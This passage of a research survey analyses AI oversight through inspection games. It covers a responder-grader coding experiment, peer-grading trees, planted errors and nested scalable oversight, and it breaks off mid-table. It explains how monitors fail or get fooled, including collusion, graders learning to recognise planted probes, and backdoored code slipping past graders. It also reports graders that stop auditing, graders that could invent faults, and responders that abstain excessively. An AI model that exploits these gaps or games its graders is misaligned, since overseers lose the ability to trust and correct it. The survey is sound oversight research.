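If the designer lowers r_M from −1 to −3, the audit probability q halves to 0.5/4. The share of good outputs stays at 53%, because the formula for p does not contain r_M. The table compares this change with two changes to the grader's rewards.

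| Rewards | Good outputs | Audits | Bad outputs that escape audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 53% | 25% | 35% |
| Harsher penalty, r_M = −3 | 53% | 12.5% | 41% |
| Cheaper audits, r_audit = 0.05 | 63% | 25% | 27.5% |
| Larger reward for a catch, r_catch = 2 | 72% | 25% | 21% |

This happens because each player's behaviour has to keep the other indifferent. The grader audits just often enough to remove the responder's incentive to err, so a harsher penalty means fewer audits. The responder errs just often enough that the grader neither gains nor loses by auditing, and that error rate doesn't depend on the penalty. It does fall when audits take fewer resources, because auditing is then worthwhile when errors are rarer. A harsher penalty makes matters slightly worse for anyone who relies on the outputs, because more of the errors go undetected.

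This is an old result about inspection games, in which one side may break a rule and the other may pay to inspect. Melvin Dresher analysed one for RAND in 1962, on sampling inspections under arms control agreements. The application to crime came later, as a challenge to Gary Becker, who in 1968 had treated an offender as someone who weighs the gain from an offence against the chance of detection and the size of the penalty. Becker concluded that the best deterrent combines the maximum penalty with minimal effort at detection. According to Dominic Spengler of the University of York, the political scientist George Tsebelis replied that this holds only if detection is not itself somebody's choice. *Penalty has no Impact on Crime* (Tsebelis, 1990) modelled crime as a game between criminals and the police. *Penalty and Crime* (Tsebelis, 1993) found that, at equilibrium, a change in penalties alters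 what the police do but not the level of crime. After the 1990 paper, Tsebelis also obtained this result from two other models, one in which both sides lack information and one with more strategies.

Pradiptyo (2007) disputed the result in *Does Punishment Matter?*, which broke the payoffs into smaller parts, filled in their values from empirical studies, and found that severity may affect offending. Agarwal and colleagues review laboratory experiments on the game by Heiko Rauhut and others, and report that higher punishment reduces inspection, as predicted, but that offenders also respond to the penalty more than they would in equilibrium.

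In 1974 Becker and George Stigler argued that people who enforce the law need incentives too, and proposed rewards large enough to make collusion with offenders irrational. They were concerned with bribery, while the grader here merely stops looking, but in both cases the behaviour of the party under inspection depends on the inspector's reward. The effect of such rewards is less certain than the last row of the table suggests. Andreozzi (2004), in *Rewarding Policemen Increases Crime. Another Surprising Result from the Inspection Game*, reached the opposite conclusion, so the direction of the effect seems to depend on details of the game that a designer of graders would have to get right.

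### Why training does not settle at the equilibrium

Agarwal and colleagues do not claim that the formula is new, and they do not expect trained models to match it. They note that the equilibrium is not generally a stable attractor, so a responder and a grader that learn by small steps may not move toward it, or stay there if they reach it.

At equilibrium, the grader audits 25% of outputs, which makes the responder indifferent. But the grader's own reward is the same whether it audits 25%, 20% or none, so its training signal doesn't keep it at the right rate.

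If the grader's audit rate drifts up to 30%, the deterrence margin becomes 0.3 × 2 − 0.5 = 0.1, so training pushes the responder toward good outputs. By the time 70% of outputs are good, the audit margin is 0.8 − 0.7 × 1.5 = −0.25, and training pushes the grader to audit less. When the audit rate falls below 25%, the deterrence margin turns negative, and the responder starts to get worse while the grader is still cutting back. The two circle the equilibrium, and with steps of finite size they spiral away from it. If both update at once, and each step moves a probability by a tenth of the corresponding margin, a suitably weighted squared distance from the equilibrium grows by 3% per step. The paper cites general theorems showing that common learning rules can cycle in games and cannot make a mixed equilibrium both stable and attracting.

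In such a process, a harsher penalty can seem to work for some time before the paradox of penalties sets in. When the designer lowers r_M to −3, the grader is still auditing at 25%, so the deterrence margin jumps from 0 to 0.5 and the responder improves. Auditing then lowers the grader's expected payoff, so the grader audits less, which weakens the deterrence that produced the improvement.

Another obstacle is that the formula gives one pair of probabilities for each prompt, but a single set of model weights has to serve all prompts. There may be no available setting of the weights that produces the pair solving the equations for a given prompt.

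Agarwal and colleagues therefore propose changing the rewards during training. Ideally, the responder would produce good outputs and the grader would rarely need to audit, but no fixed rewards make that combination an equilibrium as long as Ω is positive. Because models change their behaviour gradually, an outer loop that keeps adjusting the rewards might hold them near that combination. The designer assigns a value to each possible outcome, separate from the training rewards. The loop then picks a set of rewards, lets both models adapt, measures the value of the outcomes on fresh problems and picks again.

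### The coding experiment

The experiment uses Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct as both responder and grader. The responder reads a programming problem and either writes Python code or abstains. The grader reads the problem and the code, then either abstains or writes a single test that should fail if the code is faulty. This grader has more information than the one in the theory because it sees the output before deciding whether to object. The trusted grader is a program that runs the code against both known tests and the grader's test.

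| Outcome | Value to the designer |
|---|---|
| Correct code, no false alarm | 1.0 |
| Faulty code, caught by the grader | 0.5 |
| Responder abstains | 0.1 |
| Correct code, wrongly flagged | −0.3 |
| Faulty code, missed by the grader | −1.0 |

Truncated code scores 0. Agarwal and colleagues present these numbers as one reasonable ordering of outcomes and don't claim they are the right ones.

The training set contained 3,609 problems, nine tenths of them from APPS and the rest from MBPP and HumanEval+. Training ran for 80 rounds. In each round, the responder trained for 75 steps while the grader stayed fixed, and then the grader trained for 75 steps while the responder stayed fixed. The training method, GRPO, samples eight answers to the same prompt and raises the probability of those that score above the group's average.

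Between rounds, a controller chose one of eight reward profiles. One is the default, and the others, for example, make abstention more attractive, raise the penalty for being caught or the reward for catching an error, or penalize false alarms more heavily. The controller keeps a running estimate of the designer's value under each profile, giving recent rounds more weight. To choose, it draws a random score around each estimate, with a wider spread for profiles it has seldom used, and picks the profile with the highest score. This method, Thompson sampling, balances trying uncertain profiles against repeating good ones. In an earlier toy version with two tiny neural networks, several such methods reached similar values, and Thompson sampling reached them early.

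The first of three baselines trained only the responder, with a reward of 1 for correct code and 0 for anything else. The second trained both models on fixed rewards of 0 or 1. The third trained both on the default profile throughout. A hallucination is faulty code that the responder submitted instead of abstaining. The comparison counts hallucinations as a share of all the responder's samples, with eight samples for each of 200 held-out problems.

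| Training | Hallucination rate after 80 rounds |
|---|---|
| Changing rewards | 28.6% |
| Default profile, fixed | 59.8% |
| Rewards of 0 or 1, fixed | 60.8% |
| Responder alone | 62.2% |

All runs began near 62%, so only the changing rewards made much difference. They brought the rate 52% below the best baseline. On 400 problems from LiveCodeBench, a separate set of programming-contest tasks, the rate was 56.75% with changing rewards and 84% with fixed rewards of 0 or 1, a relative reduction of 32%. The responder trained with changing rewards also had the highest success rate on the LiveCodeBench problems it attempted.

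But its overall success rate there was lower than under fixed rewards of 0 or 1, and it was worth less to the designer than the untrained model. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to excessive abstention on unfamiliar problems. The value table may explain how a model can hallucinate less and still score lower. Faulty code that the grader catches is worth 0.5, while an abstention is worth only 0.1. If the grader catches more than about 73% of faulty code, a wrong attempt is worth more on average than an abstention.

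### Better coding or better judgment about when to answer?

The researchers found where the reduction comes from with an ablation, a test that disables one part of a system. They stopped the trained responder from abstaining, so it had to answer everything.

| Problems | Failure rate where it would have abstained | Failure rate on all problems |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out set | 86% | 58% |
| LiveCodeBench | 99% | 85% |

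The abstentions were well chosen, since the responder would have failed most of those problems. But the last column shows little improvement in the code. On LiveCodeBench, the untrained model submitted faulty code 85.25% of the time, about as often as the trained model did when it could not abstain. These figures and the hallucination rates imply that the trained responder abstained on roughly a third of the held-out problems and gave up a correct answer on about one problem in twenty. The responder mainly learned when to abstain, which is a gain if undetected errors do serious harm. This fits the theory, in which the responder changes its behavior but not its ability.

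Directly rewarding abstention, the simplest way to encourage it, failed when Agarwal and colleagues tried it in a further run. They trained the responder without a grader and gave it a reward of 0.1 for abstaining. It abstained on 97.5% of the held-out problems, solved 1.5%, and abstained on all 400 from LiveCodeBench. The main baseline without a grader, which received no reward for abstaining, did not abstain on nearly every problem, so the lack of a grader alone does not explain the result.

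A model that maximised its expected reward would not have collapsed into abstaining either. The reward is 1 for correct code and 0.1 for abstaining, so attempting a problem is worthwhile if the chance of success is above 10%, and a model of this kind solves around two fifths of the held-out set when it has to answer. The training method probably caused the collapse. When the model never solves a problem, an abstention scores highest in its group of eight answers, so training makes abstention more likely. If that habit spreads to easier problems, correct attempts become too rare for training to reinforce. The set-up also had nothing to pull the model back toward its original behaviour.

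The grader also collapsed in one run. Under the fixed default profile, it was abstaining on 99.7% of the code it saw by round 46, and the designer's value stayed negative throughout. Agarwal and colleagues say this is what the theory predicts, because the responder became more competent and auditing was no longer worthwhile once correct code was common. The held-out results fit that explanation only partly, since about 60% of the responder's samples were still faulty at the end. The default rewards may be another cause. The grader scored 1 for a catch, −1 for a false alarm, −2 for an invalid test and 0 for abstaining on faulty code. A grader that often wrote unusable tests could have scored best by abstaining even while errors were common.

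The changing rewards avoided both collapses, but it is less clear that the controller learned which profiles work. Over 80 rounds it used each of the eight profiles between 8 and 11 times, which looks close to plain rotation. Its final estimates ranged only from 0.260 to 0.278, and the default profile, which failed when used alone, came third. None of the baselines switched profiles at random, so the experiment supports changing the rewards more strongly than it supports choosing them by Thompson sampling.

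A related ablation varied how often the controller acted but kept total training about the same. Forty long rounds gave better results than 80, and 160 short ones gave the worst, presumably because the models had too little time to adapt before the rewards changed again.

The researchers also tested 64 pairings of responders and graders from different stages of the run. Averaged over graders, the designer's value rose from 0.049 with the untrained responder to 0.242 with the final one. Averaged over responders, it rose from 0.043 with the untrained grader to 0.197 with the round 22 grader, then gradually fell to 0.173. The final responder scored 0.176 even with the untrained grader. By the end of the run, most of the benefit therefore came from the responder, and the grader's later training added little. Using a grader with 3 billion parameters instead of 7 billion still gave a final value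 of 0.17.

The grader's objections were of limited use for fixing code. When the responder could revise its code after seeing the failing test, the pair trained with changing rewards fixed 10 faulty solutions and broke 13 correct ones. The pair trained on rewards of 0 or 1 fixed 15 and broke 4.

Each training method had one run with one random seed, so chance could explain part of the differences between methods. Agarwal and colleagues also point out that code is unusually easy to check, that real systems of cooperating models are more complicated than this game, and that the designer's values would need recalibrating for new kinds of problems. The extra grader makes training slower and more expensive for the same number of steps. The work also doesn't show that the method would withstand collusion between the two models. The most important limit on using the method elsewhere is that it needs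 an outside source of truth to assign the rewards.

### When the outside verdict is noisy

The paper's appendix considers the case where the procedure behind the audit makes mistakes. Suppose it flags 80% of bad outputs and 20% of good ones as bad. An audit then deters only 60% (80% minus 20%) as much as an error-free one. In the worked example, the grader would have to audit 42% of outputs, up from 25%, to cancel the same temptation. If the responder also produces the opposite of what it aims at in a tenth of cases, the grader would have to audit 52%.

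Noise in the audit procedure lets the grader earn rewards even when there are no errors to catch. In this version, the grader receives r_catch whenever the procedure condemns an output, rightly or wrongly, and loses r_fp whenever the procedure clears one. If all outputs are good, an audit still wrongly condemns one in five, so the grader earns 0.2 × r_catch − 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 per audit on average, which is positive when r_catch exceeds 3. Above that point, the grader audits everything and the responder always aims for good outputs. This equilibrium is stable and produces the best possible conduct, but the designer has to pay for an audit of every output, and the grader's profit depends on false convictions by the procedure meant to keep it honest.

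### Taking the audit rate out of the grader's hands

The paradox of penalties arises because the grader chooses how often to audit. A designer who can commit to a fixed rate avoids it, and a second appendix to the paper proposes such a scheme. The grader reads every answer and sends those it flags to an outside judge, which may be a person, a debate or another evaluator. Each unflagged answer also goes to the judge with a fixed probability ρ, and neither model can predict which ones will. If a missed error is found, it can count against both models, so the grader cannot avoid penalties by never flagging anything.

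Suppose the judge is accurate and the grader never flags. The responder then faces an audit with probability ρ, and it prefers to produce a good output if ρ(r_A − r_M) is greater than Ω. With the earlier values, ρ must be above 25%. This threshold falls to 12.5% if r_M is −3 and to 5% if r_M is −9. Harsher penalties now deter bad outputs, as Becker said they would, because nobody cuts back on auditing in response.

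Random review guarantees that every error has some chance of being found, but a small chance deters only if the penalty is large compared with the temptation. The grader's flags can also undermine deterrence. If 10% of bad outputs and 50% of good ones reach a judge with the error rates above, a bad output leads to a conviction 8% of the time and a good one 10% of the time. In that case, punishing convictions more harshly makes the responder worse. The judged answers are also no longer a fair sample, since they include every flagged one. Estimating the designer's value therefore requires weighting each randomly reviewed answer by 1/ρ, which makes the estimate very noisy when ρ is small. Agarwal and colleagues do not work out the full equilibrium of this scheme.

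### Spot checks on a trading agent

Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium*, tried fixed-rate spot checks with language models. GPT-4.1 played both a trader, who proposes a trade, and a risk manager, who accepts or rejects it. The trader could attach a short written explanation and four claims in a fixed format, covering its intent, risk, exposure to price movements and confidence. With probability *q*, the risk manager audited the proposal by checking randomly chosen claims against the truth. The audit budget *B* set how many claims it checked. About half the proposals were borderline cases that complied with the rules but came within 8% of a limit.

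The table below shows the results for the three budgets with an audit probability of 0.3. Bad approvals are accepted trades that break the rules, and the rate is their share of all accepted trades. Each row averages five runs of 200 proposals.

| Claims checked per audit | Bad approvals | Borderline trades approved | Audits that found a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6% | 99% | 0% |
| 2 | 1.2% | 98% | 22% |
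| 4 | 1.0% | 98% | 26% |

There were no more bad approvals when the risk manager checked one claim than when it checked all four. Bańka and Chudziak interpret this as strong deterrence, with the trader reporting honestly throughout because the risk manager might check any claim.

Their own formula makes that reading doubtful. A trader gains *V* if a bad trade goes through and loses *L* if an audit exposes it. Ignoring the small cost of writing the claims, honesty is the better strategy only if the probability of detection is at least V/(V + L), which is one third when V = 1 and L = 2. Audits happened only 30% of the time, so even perfect audits would have fallen short of that threshold. If one of the four claims is false and the risk manager checks only one, the probability of detection is 7.5%. When cheating was more tempting, with V = 2 and L = 1, the threshold rose to two thirds, yet only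 0.4% of accepted trades were bad. A strategic trader would have cheated in all these settings.

In the standard setting, bad approvals also stayed below 1% with no audits. The simplest explanation is that GPT-4.1 seldom tried to get bad trades approved, whatever the payoffs in its prompt. It could not learn that cheating would raise its payoff, because each negotiation happened once and no training followed. The differences between budgets are also small. A rate of 1.2% is at most a dozen trades in a thousand proposals, and what appears to be the same full-audit setting gave 0.2% in one set of runs and 1.0% in another.

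The claims themselves had the larger effect. The risk manager approved more than 96% of borderline trades at every audit rate when proposals included claims, but without claims it approved 9% when there were no audits and none when it audited everything. Much of this gap comes from the acceptance rule, since it tells the risk manager to reject borderline proposals without checkable claims, and every borderline proposal was in fact compliant. Bańka and Chudziak acknowledge that they did not test explanations in ordinary prose, so the benefit of the format is hard to separate from the benefit of extra information. They also assumed that audits always reveal the truth, and used one model with fixed prompts. A test of deterrence would need a trader that trains on its rewards for many rounds, with audit rates both above and below the rate at which cheating no longer raises its expected reward.

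## Hierarchies of graders with a trusted grader at the top

In the auditing games above, a trusted grader decided every case brought to it. Trusted grading is usually scarce, so a designer may prefer to build a hierarchy of graders and use trusted grading to check other graders instead of outputs. Whether a small amount of trusted grading at the top can keep every lower level honest depends mainly on how many of each level's errors the level above detects.

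### The tree scheme

University teachers faced this problem before AI developers did. In peer grading, students mark one another's homework, and part of each student's mark depends on how closely their grades agree with the consensus. *Incentives for Truthful Peer Grading* (de Alfaro, Shavlovsky and Polychronopoulos, 2015) describes a class of 83 students in which a growing number gave everything top marks. They avoided reading the homework and still earned good marks for accuracy, because the consensus had also risen to top marks. By the 13th of 27 assignments, 60% of the students were doing this, and students who graded carefully lost marks for disagreeing.

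The simplest remedy is for the instructor, the trusted grader here, to mark a random sample of the submissions and judge students against those marks. The chance *p* that the sample includes a submission a given student has marked must satisfy *p* > √(*C*/(ασ²)), where *C* is the effort a student spends reading a submission, α is the weight of grading accuracy in the student's mark, and σ is the error, in grade points, that the instructor will tolerate. In the paper's example, reading a submission takes five minutes and *p* must be at least one half. If 100 students mark five submissions each, the instructor must mark 13 to reach that level. By the same calculation, a class of 1,000 would need about 130, so the instructor's work grows with the class.

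This flat scheme seems to have worked. Before instructors could add their own grades in the peer-grading tool CrowdGrader, 24.3% of students gave top marks to everything they graded. On 31 assignments where instructors did add grades, the figure was 11.3%, and the instructors confirmed about 73% of the top grades to within 10%. But instructors chose whether to add grades, so other differences between the classes may explain part of the drop.

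To keep the instructor's work constant, de Alfaro and colleagues arrange the graders in a tree, which they build from the bottom up:

1. The submissions form the bottom row. Each student on the lowest level of graders receives up to *K* of them.
2. Up to *K* of these students get a common checker, who is another student. The designer picks one submission at random from each student's pile, and the checker grades the submissions picked.
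3. The same step repeats for the checkers, and for their checkers, until at most *K* students remain. The instructor checks those.

Every checker has exactly one submission in common with each student below them in the hierarchy. Everyone grades submissions, and nobody has to review a review. If a checker *x* gives the common submission the grade *g*ₓ and the student *y* gives it *g*ᵧ, the student's loss is (*g*ₓ − *g*ᵧ)². A larger loss means a lower mark for grading. Students do not know which of their submissions the checker has also graded.

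With *K* = 5, an instructor who grades five submissions can head a hierarchy of four levels of 5, 25, 125 and 625 students, who together cover 3,125 submissions. A fifth level raises that to 15,625, and the instructor still grades only five. The number of levels between the instructor and the bottom row grows roughly as the logarithm of the number of submissions.

The proof that accurate grading is an equilibrium works down from the top of the hierarchy. By assumption, the instructor gives every submission its true grade *q*. A student directly below knows that the instructor has graded one of the submissions she grades, but not which one, so her expected loss is the average of (*g* − *q*)² over all of them. This loss is zero only if she gives every submission its true grade. The students on the next level then have checkers who grade truthfully, so the same reasoning applies to them and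 to each level below.

De Alfaro and colleagues state in their introduction that accurate grading is an equilibrium and rewards students more than any other. Their theorem proves the stronger result that it is the only equilibrium. Students will not all keep carelessly giving everything top marks, because those directly below the instructor would gain by stopping.

This version of the proof ignores the effort of grading and assumes that the instructor makes no mistakes. Random mistakes by a checker would do little harm, because they add the same amount to a student's expected loss whatever grade she gives. A consistent bias is worse because it spreads down the tree. If a checker adds one point to every grade, the students below minimise their losses by adding one point too, and so do the students below them.

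### When a check misses errors

When grading takes effort, the students need a penalty that outweighs the effort they save by being careless. De Alfaro and colleagues give the condition *P* > *K*(*H* − *D*), where *H* is the effort of grading honestly, *D* the effort of grading carelessly and *P* the penalty for being caught. The factor *K* appears because the checker sees only one in *K* of a student's verdicts. The condition assumes that the checker notices every careless verdict it sees.

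Suppose instead that the checker detects only a share *d* of the errors in the verdicts it sees. Assume that careful grading takes 1 more unit of effort than careless grading, that careless verdicts are wrong, and that a detected error brings a penalty equivalent to 10 units of effort. With *K* = 5, the checker sees 20% of verdicts, so a careless verdict brings an average penalty of 0.2 × 10 × *d* = 2*d*. The grader is better off grading carefully only if 2*d* is more than 1, so the checker must detect more than half of the errors in the verdicts it sees. At 80% detection, the average penalty is 1.6, and the grader is better off grading carefully. At 40%, it is 0.8, and a strategic grader gains 0.2 per verdict by not reading the output.

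A failure at one level removes the incentive to grade carefully at every level below it. Suppose the trusted grader catches 80% of the errors on the first level, but the first level catches only 40% of those on the second. Graders on the second level stop reading, and their grades no longer depend on quality. Third-level graders then have no reason to look for errors, even if they are perfectly able to detect them, because their checkers cannot tell careful work from careless work. If the second level gives everything top marks, a third-level grader is even penalized for an honest low grade, because the loss function compares its grade with its checker's.

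Above the threshold, adding levels does not make the grading worse. If every checker detects 80% of errors and every grader responds to the penalty, all of them grade carefully, whether the tree has two levels or ten.

The threshold rises if checkers also flag good work. With a detection rate of *d* and a false alarm rate of *f*, a careful grader loses 1 + 2*f* on average and a careless one loses 2*d*, so careful grading is the better choice only if detection exceeds false alarms by more than 50 percentage points. At 80% detection and 30% false alarms, the grader is indifferent between the two.

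It also rises when most outputs are good, because a careless pass is then usually right. In the paper's classroom example, grades run from 0 to 10. If the average submission deserves 9.5 and the variance is 1, a student who gives everything a 10 has an expected loss of 1 + 0.5² = 1.25 on a submission that the checker grades. Spread over five submissions, that is 0.25 each, barely enough to offset the value de Alfaro and colleagues put on 20 minutes of reading.

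A designer can compensate for weak detection with a harsher penalty. At 40% detection, raising the penalty for a detected careless verdict from 10 to 30 brings the average penalty per careless verdict to 2.4. This works as it does under a fixed audit rate, because the tree sets how many verdicts each checker reviews. But a checker can still review them carelessly if the level above is weak.

Collusion is harder to deal with because the equilibrium proof considers only one student changing strategy at a time, while a checker and a student could agree on which submission they have in common, or agree to give it top marks. *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains* (Strulovici, 2021) studies a chain of guardians in which each monitors the next and any two neighbours can make a deal to avoid a punishment. If none of the guardians has ethical motives, monitoring is impossible unless rewards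 or punishments are unbounded. Random assignment and anonymity make such deals harder among students because they do not know who their checker is. These measures help less with copies of one AI model, which may make the same errors without any agreement.

### Secretly planted violations

Another way to check a grader is to plant a violation and see whether the grader reports it. *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?* (Rahman, 2012) shows that this can motivate a grader whose observations are private and take effort to make. Rahman's 2010 working paper of the same title opens with the example of Ann, a restaurant owner who employs Bob to compare the till with the night's bills. If she pays him a bonus for reporting a mismatch, he will report one without looking. If the bonus is for reporting no mismatch, he will report none, again without looking. A fixed wage gives him no reason to lie, but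 it also gives him no reason to count the money.

Rahman proposes that Ann occasionally take money from the till without telling Bob. On those nights she pays him only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights only if he reports none. Bob therefore has to count the money to know which report will earn his wage.

In a second example, a worker called Friday can work or shirk, and a grader called Robinson can check him at a cost of 1. The employer secretly tells Friday either to work, with probability μ, or to shirk. When the employer has asked for a check, Robinson receives 1/μ for correctly reporting work and 1/(1 − μ) for correctly reporting shirking. If Robinson checks, he expects to receive 2 and keeps 1 after the cost of checking. If he doesn't check and always gives the same report, he expects to receive 1 with either report. The two options are therefore equally good at these payments,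 and raising both payments by the same factor makes checking strictly better.

If Friday shirks on instruction 10% of the time, Robinson's payments are 1.11 for reporting work and 10 for reporting shirking. At 1%, the payment for reporting shirking rises to 100. Instructing Friday to shirk less often therefore loses less work but requires larger rewards, and Rahman acknowledges that real payments may have limits. The employer can likewise have Robinson check only occasionally, as long as Friday is paid enough when a check confirms his work.

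The employer here is a trusted grader who doesn't need to inspect anything because she already knows which errors she planted. The scheme also addresses a weakness of graders that are rewarded only for finding real errors. In the coding experiment of Agarwal and colleagues, one grader almost stopped objecting, which they attributed to errors becoming rare. Regularly planting errors would keep checking worthwhile however good the responder became.

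Rahman also answers the worry that every grader needs another grader above it. If Robinson departs from careful checking in a way that can ever change how often he makes each report, the employer can plant a situation that exposes the departure and make it unprofitable. If the departure leaves those frequencies the same whatever Friday does, it catches shirking as well as careful checking would, and nobody needs to prevent it. Rahman proves that when everyone has finitely many options, this reasoning ends at some form of checking that the grader has no reason to abandon.

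The phrase "whatever Friday does" creates a difficulty for learned graders, because a developer can plant only errors that somebody has thought of. A grader trained on them may learn to recognise planted errors by their style and still miss the errors responders naturally make. This shortcut is detectable in Rahman's terms, but detecting it would take a planted error that the developer does not have.

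The contract is also open to collusion, since Friday can tell Robinson what his instructions were. Rahman points out that ignoring such messages remains an equilibrium. With only these two agents, however, no payment scheme can prevent Robinson from buying the information. Adding a second worker makes a collusion-proof arrangement possible.

Many institutions already use versions of the contract. Rahman lists American airport security, which superimposes images of bombs on inspectors' screens, and retailers that send mystery shoppers to evaluate their staff. The online labour market Mechanical Turk mixes images of known quality into its image-checking tasks.

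### Items with known grades

The Mechanical Turk example requires only some items whose correct grade the designer already knows, not a violation. *Incentivizing Effort and Precision in Peer Grading* (Chakraborty, Jindal and Nath, 2018) builds a full scheme on this idea. The teaching staff first grade a small set of exam papers, called probe papers. Each student then grades equal numbers of probe and ordinary papers without knowing which are which.

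The scheme uses the probes to estimate each student's bias and reliability as a grader. The bias is the average difference between the student's grades and the true ones, and the reliability measures how tightly the errors cluster around that average. Suppose three probes deserve 5, 7 and 9, and a student gives them 6.5, 7.5 and 10. Her errors are 1.5, 0.5 and 1, so her estimated bias is 1, and the scatter around it gives a reliability of 4. When she later gives an ordinary paper an 8, the scheme counts it as a 7. It then averages that grade with the corrected grades of other students and the historical class mean, weighting each student by the square root of reliability, which is 2 for her.

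The scheme subtracts bias, so a student gains nothing by grading harshly or generously across the board, and she is not penalised for a natural tendency to do so. The scheme rewards precision with a bonus proportional to how much her grade reduces the squared error of the final result. For instance, if a paper deserves 7, and the result would be 6 without her grade and 6.5 with it, the squared error falls from 1 to 0.25 and her bonus is proportional to 0.75. The instructor learns the true grade of an ordinary paper only if its author asks for a regrade.

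Chakraborty and colleagues tested the scheme on first-year students in a computing course and compared it with a second session that used the median of the students' grades, a common method in large online courses. Their scheme produced final grades closer to the true ones.

The same probes can go to any number of graders, so the trusted grader's work stays constant without a hierarchy. Every grader is checked directly against the trusted grader's key, so there is no intermediate level that can fail. But the scheme depends heavily on graders treating probes and ordinary papers alike. Chakraborty and colleagues consider this reasonable as long as the identity of the probes stays secret. Secrecy is harder to maintain with a learned grader that meets the same items repeatedly during training and may memorise the answers. Kovařík and colleagues' warning about responders that recognise tests also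 applies to graders, because the probes are a test.

The bias correction also assumes that a grader errs by the same amount on every paper, but learned graders often have biases that depend on content. Suppose a grader scores agreeable answers two points too high and all others correctly, and half of the probes are agreeable. The scheme estimates a bias of one point and subtracts it from every grade, which leaves agreeable answers one point too high and the others one point too low. A designer would have to know the types of answer in advance and estimate the bias for each type separately.

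### Nested oversight of stronger systems

The students in a peer-grading tree have roughly equal abilities, so checkers' chances of spotting an error do not depend much on their level in the tree. In AI, the responder may be more capable than any grader the developer trusts. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) measures how the chance of successful oversight changes with the capabilities of the overseer and the system being overseen.

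The study describes oversight as a game between a responder that tries to get away with something and a grader that tries to stop it. The paper calls them Houdini and Guard. Each model receives one rating for each role, on the Elo scale used in chess. A grader with rating *E*_G beats a responder with rating *E*_H with probability

1/(1 + 10^((*E*_H − *E*_G)/400)).

Equal ratings give 50%, and a grader rated 400 points below the responder wins about 9% of the time.

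Engels and colleagues then relate a model's rating in a particular game to its general ability, measured by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on models' answers. They propose a curve with three parts. The game rating is flat while the model is too weak to play at all, then rises in a straight line as general ability increases, and is flat again once the model plays as well as the game allows. They found this shape in a simple counting game with a known best strategy, then fitted such curves, or simpler straight lines, to four oversight games.

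| Game | What the grader must do | How ratings change with general ability | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | As five villagers, identify one hidden killer by discussion and voting | Both rise, the grader's faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | Pick the correct side after reading two models argue | The grader's rises, the responder's stays flat | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot malicious behaviour hidden in a program | Both rise, the responder's faster | 10.0% |
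| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-played scenario | The grader's rises, the responder's is mostly flat | 9.4% |

A stronger responder was thus harder to catch in Mafia and Backdoor Code, but not noticeably harder in the other two games. But in Backdoor Code, stronger models won mainly because more of their backdoors worked, and their working backdoors were no more likely to fool the grader. The 51.7% for Debate is only slightly above the 50% a judge would get by picking sides at random.

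The success rates in the table are estimates for nested oversight, in which a trusted weak model vets a somewhat stronger one. If the stronger model passes, it becomes the trusted grader of a still stronger model, and so on up to the target. With *n* steps and a total gap of Δ in general ability, each grader grades a responder that is Δ/*n* points above it. Every step must succeed, so the overall probability of success is the product of the probabilities at each step. More steps make each one easier but add opportunities to fail.

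The next table shows this trade-off for a gap of 400 points, assuming both sides' ratings rise point for point with general ability. In one case, a grader has a 400-point advantage in the game over a responder of equal general ability. In the other, neither role has an advantage.

| Number of steps | Overall success, grader has the advantage | Overall success, no advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 9.1% |
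| 2 | 57.7% | 5.8% |
| 3 | 55.7% | 3.2% |
| 4 | 52.0% | 1.7% |

Two steps are best when the grader has the advantage. Engels and colleagues prove that a single step is best without it, because the odds at each step are poor and extra steps only lower the overall chance of success. They also find that when the game favours the grader, the best number of steps grows with the gap. This holds in Mafia, Debate and Wargames, where the grader's ratings rise faster than the responder's. In Backdoor Code, two steps are best over a limited range of gaps, and one step is best beyond that. Success rates generally fall as the gap widens, and they fall further when the target is a stronger system.

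In nested oversight, unlike in the peer-grading tree, the success probabilities of the steps multiply. If each step succeeds 80% of the time, all five steps in a chain succeed only 33% of the time. In the tree, an 80% detection rate was enough at any depth, because it only had to make carelessness unprofitable for graders who respond to penalties. Deterrence plays no part in nested oversight, which assumes that the responder will do harm if it can and that nobody can undo a failure. Which analysis fits a real hierarchy depends on whether the developer can repeat the check and whether training changes the model that fails it.

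The percentages deserve little weight. Engels and colleagues tested single steps and multiplied the results to get figures for several, which assumes that the steps are independent. If a model that wrongly passed one step then helped a stronger model pass the next, the true odds would be worse than the calculated ones. The deceptive behaviour came from prompts, not from training, and many of the backdoors would have been obvious to a person. The models in the study, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, are also well behind current ones.

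Weak detection also raises the penalty needed to deter errors. If a grader reviews 20% of a strong responder's outputs and catches only 10% of the errors in them, the penalty would have to exceed 50 to outweigh a saving of 1. Even a 10% false alarm rate would then cancel the deterrent.

Giving the grader information that the responder lacks can raise detection. *Graders Should Cheat* (Zhou, Arnold and colleagues, 2025) gave model-based graders correct solutions or guidelines for each problem. This allowed weaker models to rate stronger ones, and the graders did nearly as well as human experts on Olympiad-level mathematics. A developer needs a trusted solution for every problem, so the trusted work grows with the number of problems, though not with the number of answers to each. The method also doesn't help with problems that nobody has solved.

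### Checking the faults that a grader names

The other way to raise detection is to make the checker's task easier. A grader that must explain its verdict makes specific claims, and checking a claimed fault is usually easier than finding one. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek used this to train a grader of mathematical proofs.

Their first grader reads a proof, lists its faults and scores it 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it is sound apart from minor errors or omissions, and 0 if it is fundamentally flawed. It was trained on proofs that human experts had scored on the same scale. If the grader kept to the required format, its reward was 1 − |*s*′ − *s*|, where *s*′ is its own score and *s* is the experts' score.

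This reward doesn't depend on the listed faults. A grader could give a flawed proof the right score, justify it with errors that the proof doesn't contain, and still receive the full reward. A responder that used those explanations to fix its proofs would be changing steps that were already right.

Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second grader, which they call a meta-verifier, to judge the first one's analysis. Experts rated the quality of a set of analyses as 0, 0.5 or 1, and the second grader learned to predict these ratings. It was instructed to give 0 to an analysis whose claimed faults were all unfounded, and 0.5 to one that mixed real and unfounded faults. They then multiplied the first grader's reward by the second grader's score.

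The effect of the multiplication is easiest to see if the second grader makes no mistakes:

| First grader's verdict | Proof worth 0.5, old reward | Proof worth 0.5, new reward | Proof worth 0, old reward | Proof worth 0, new reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
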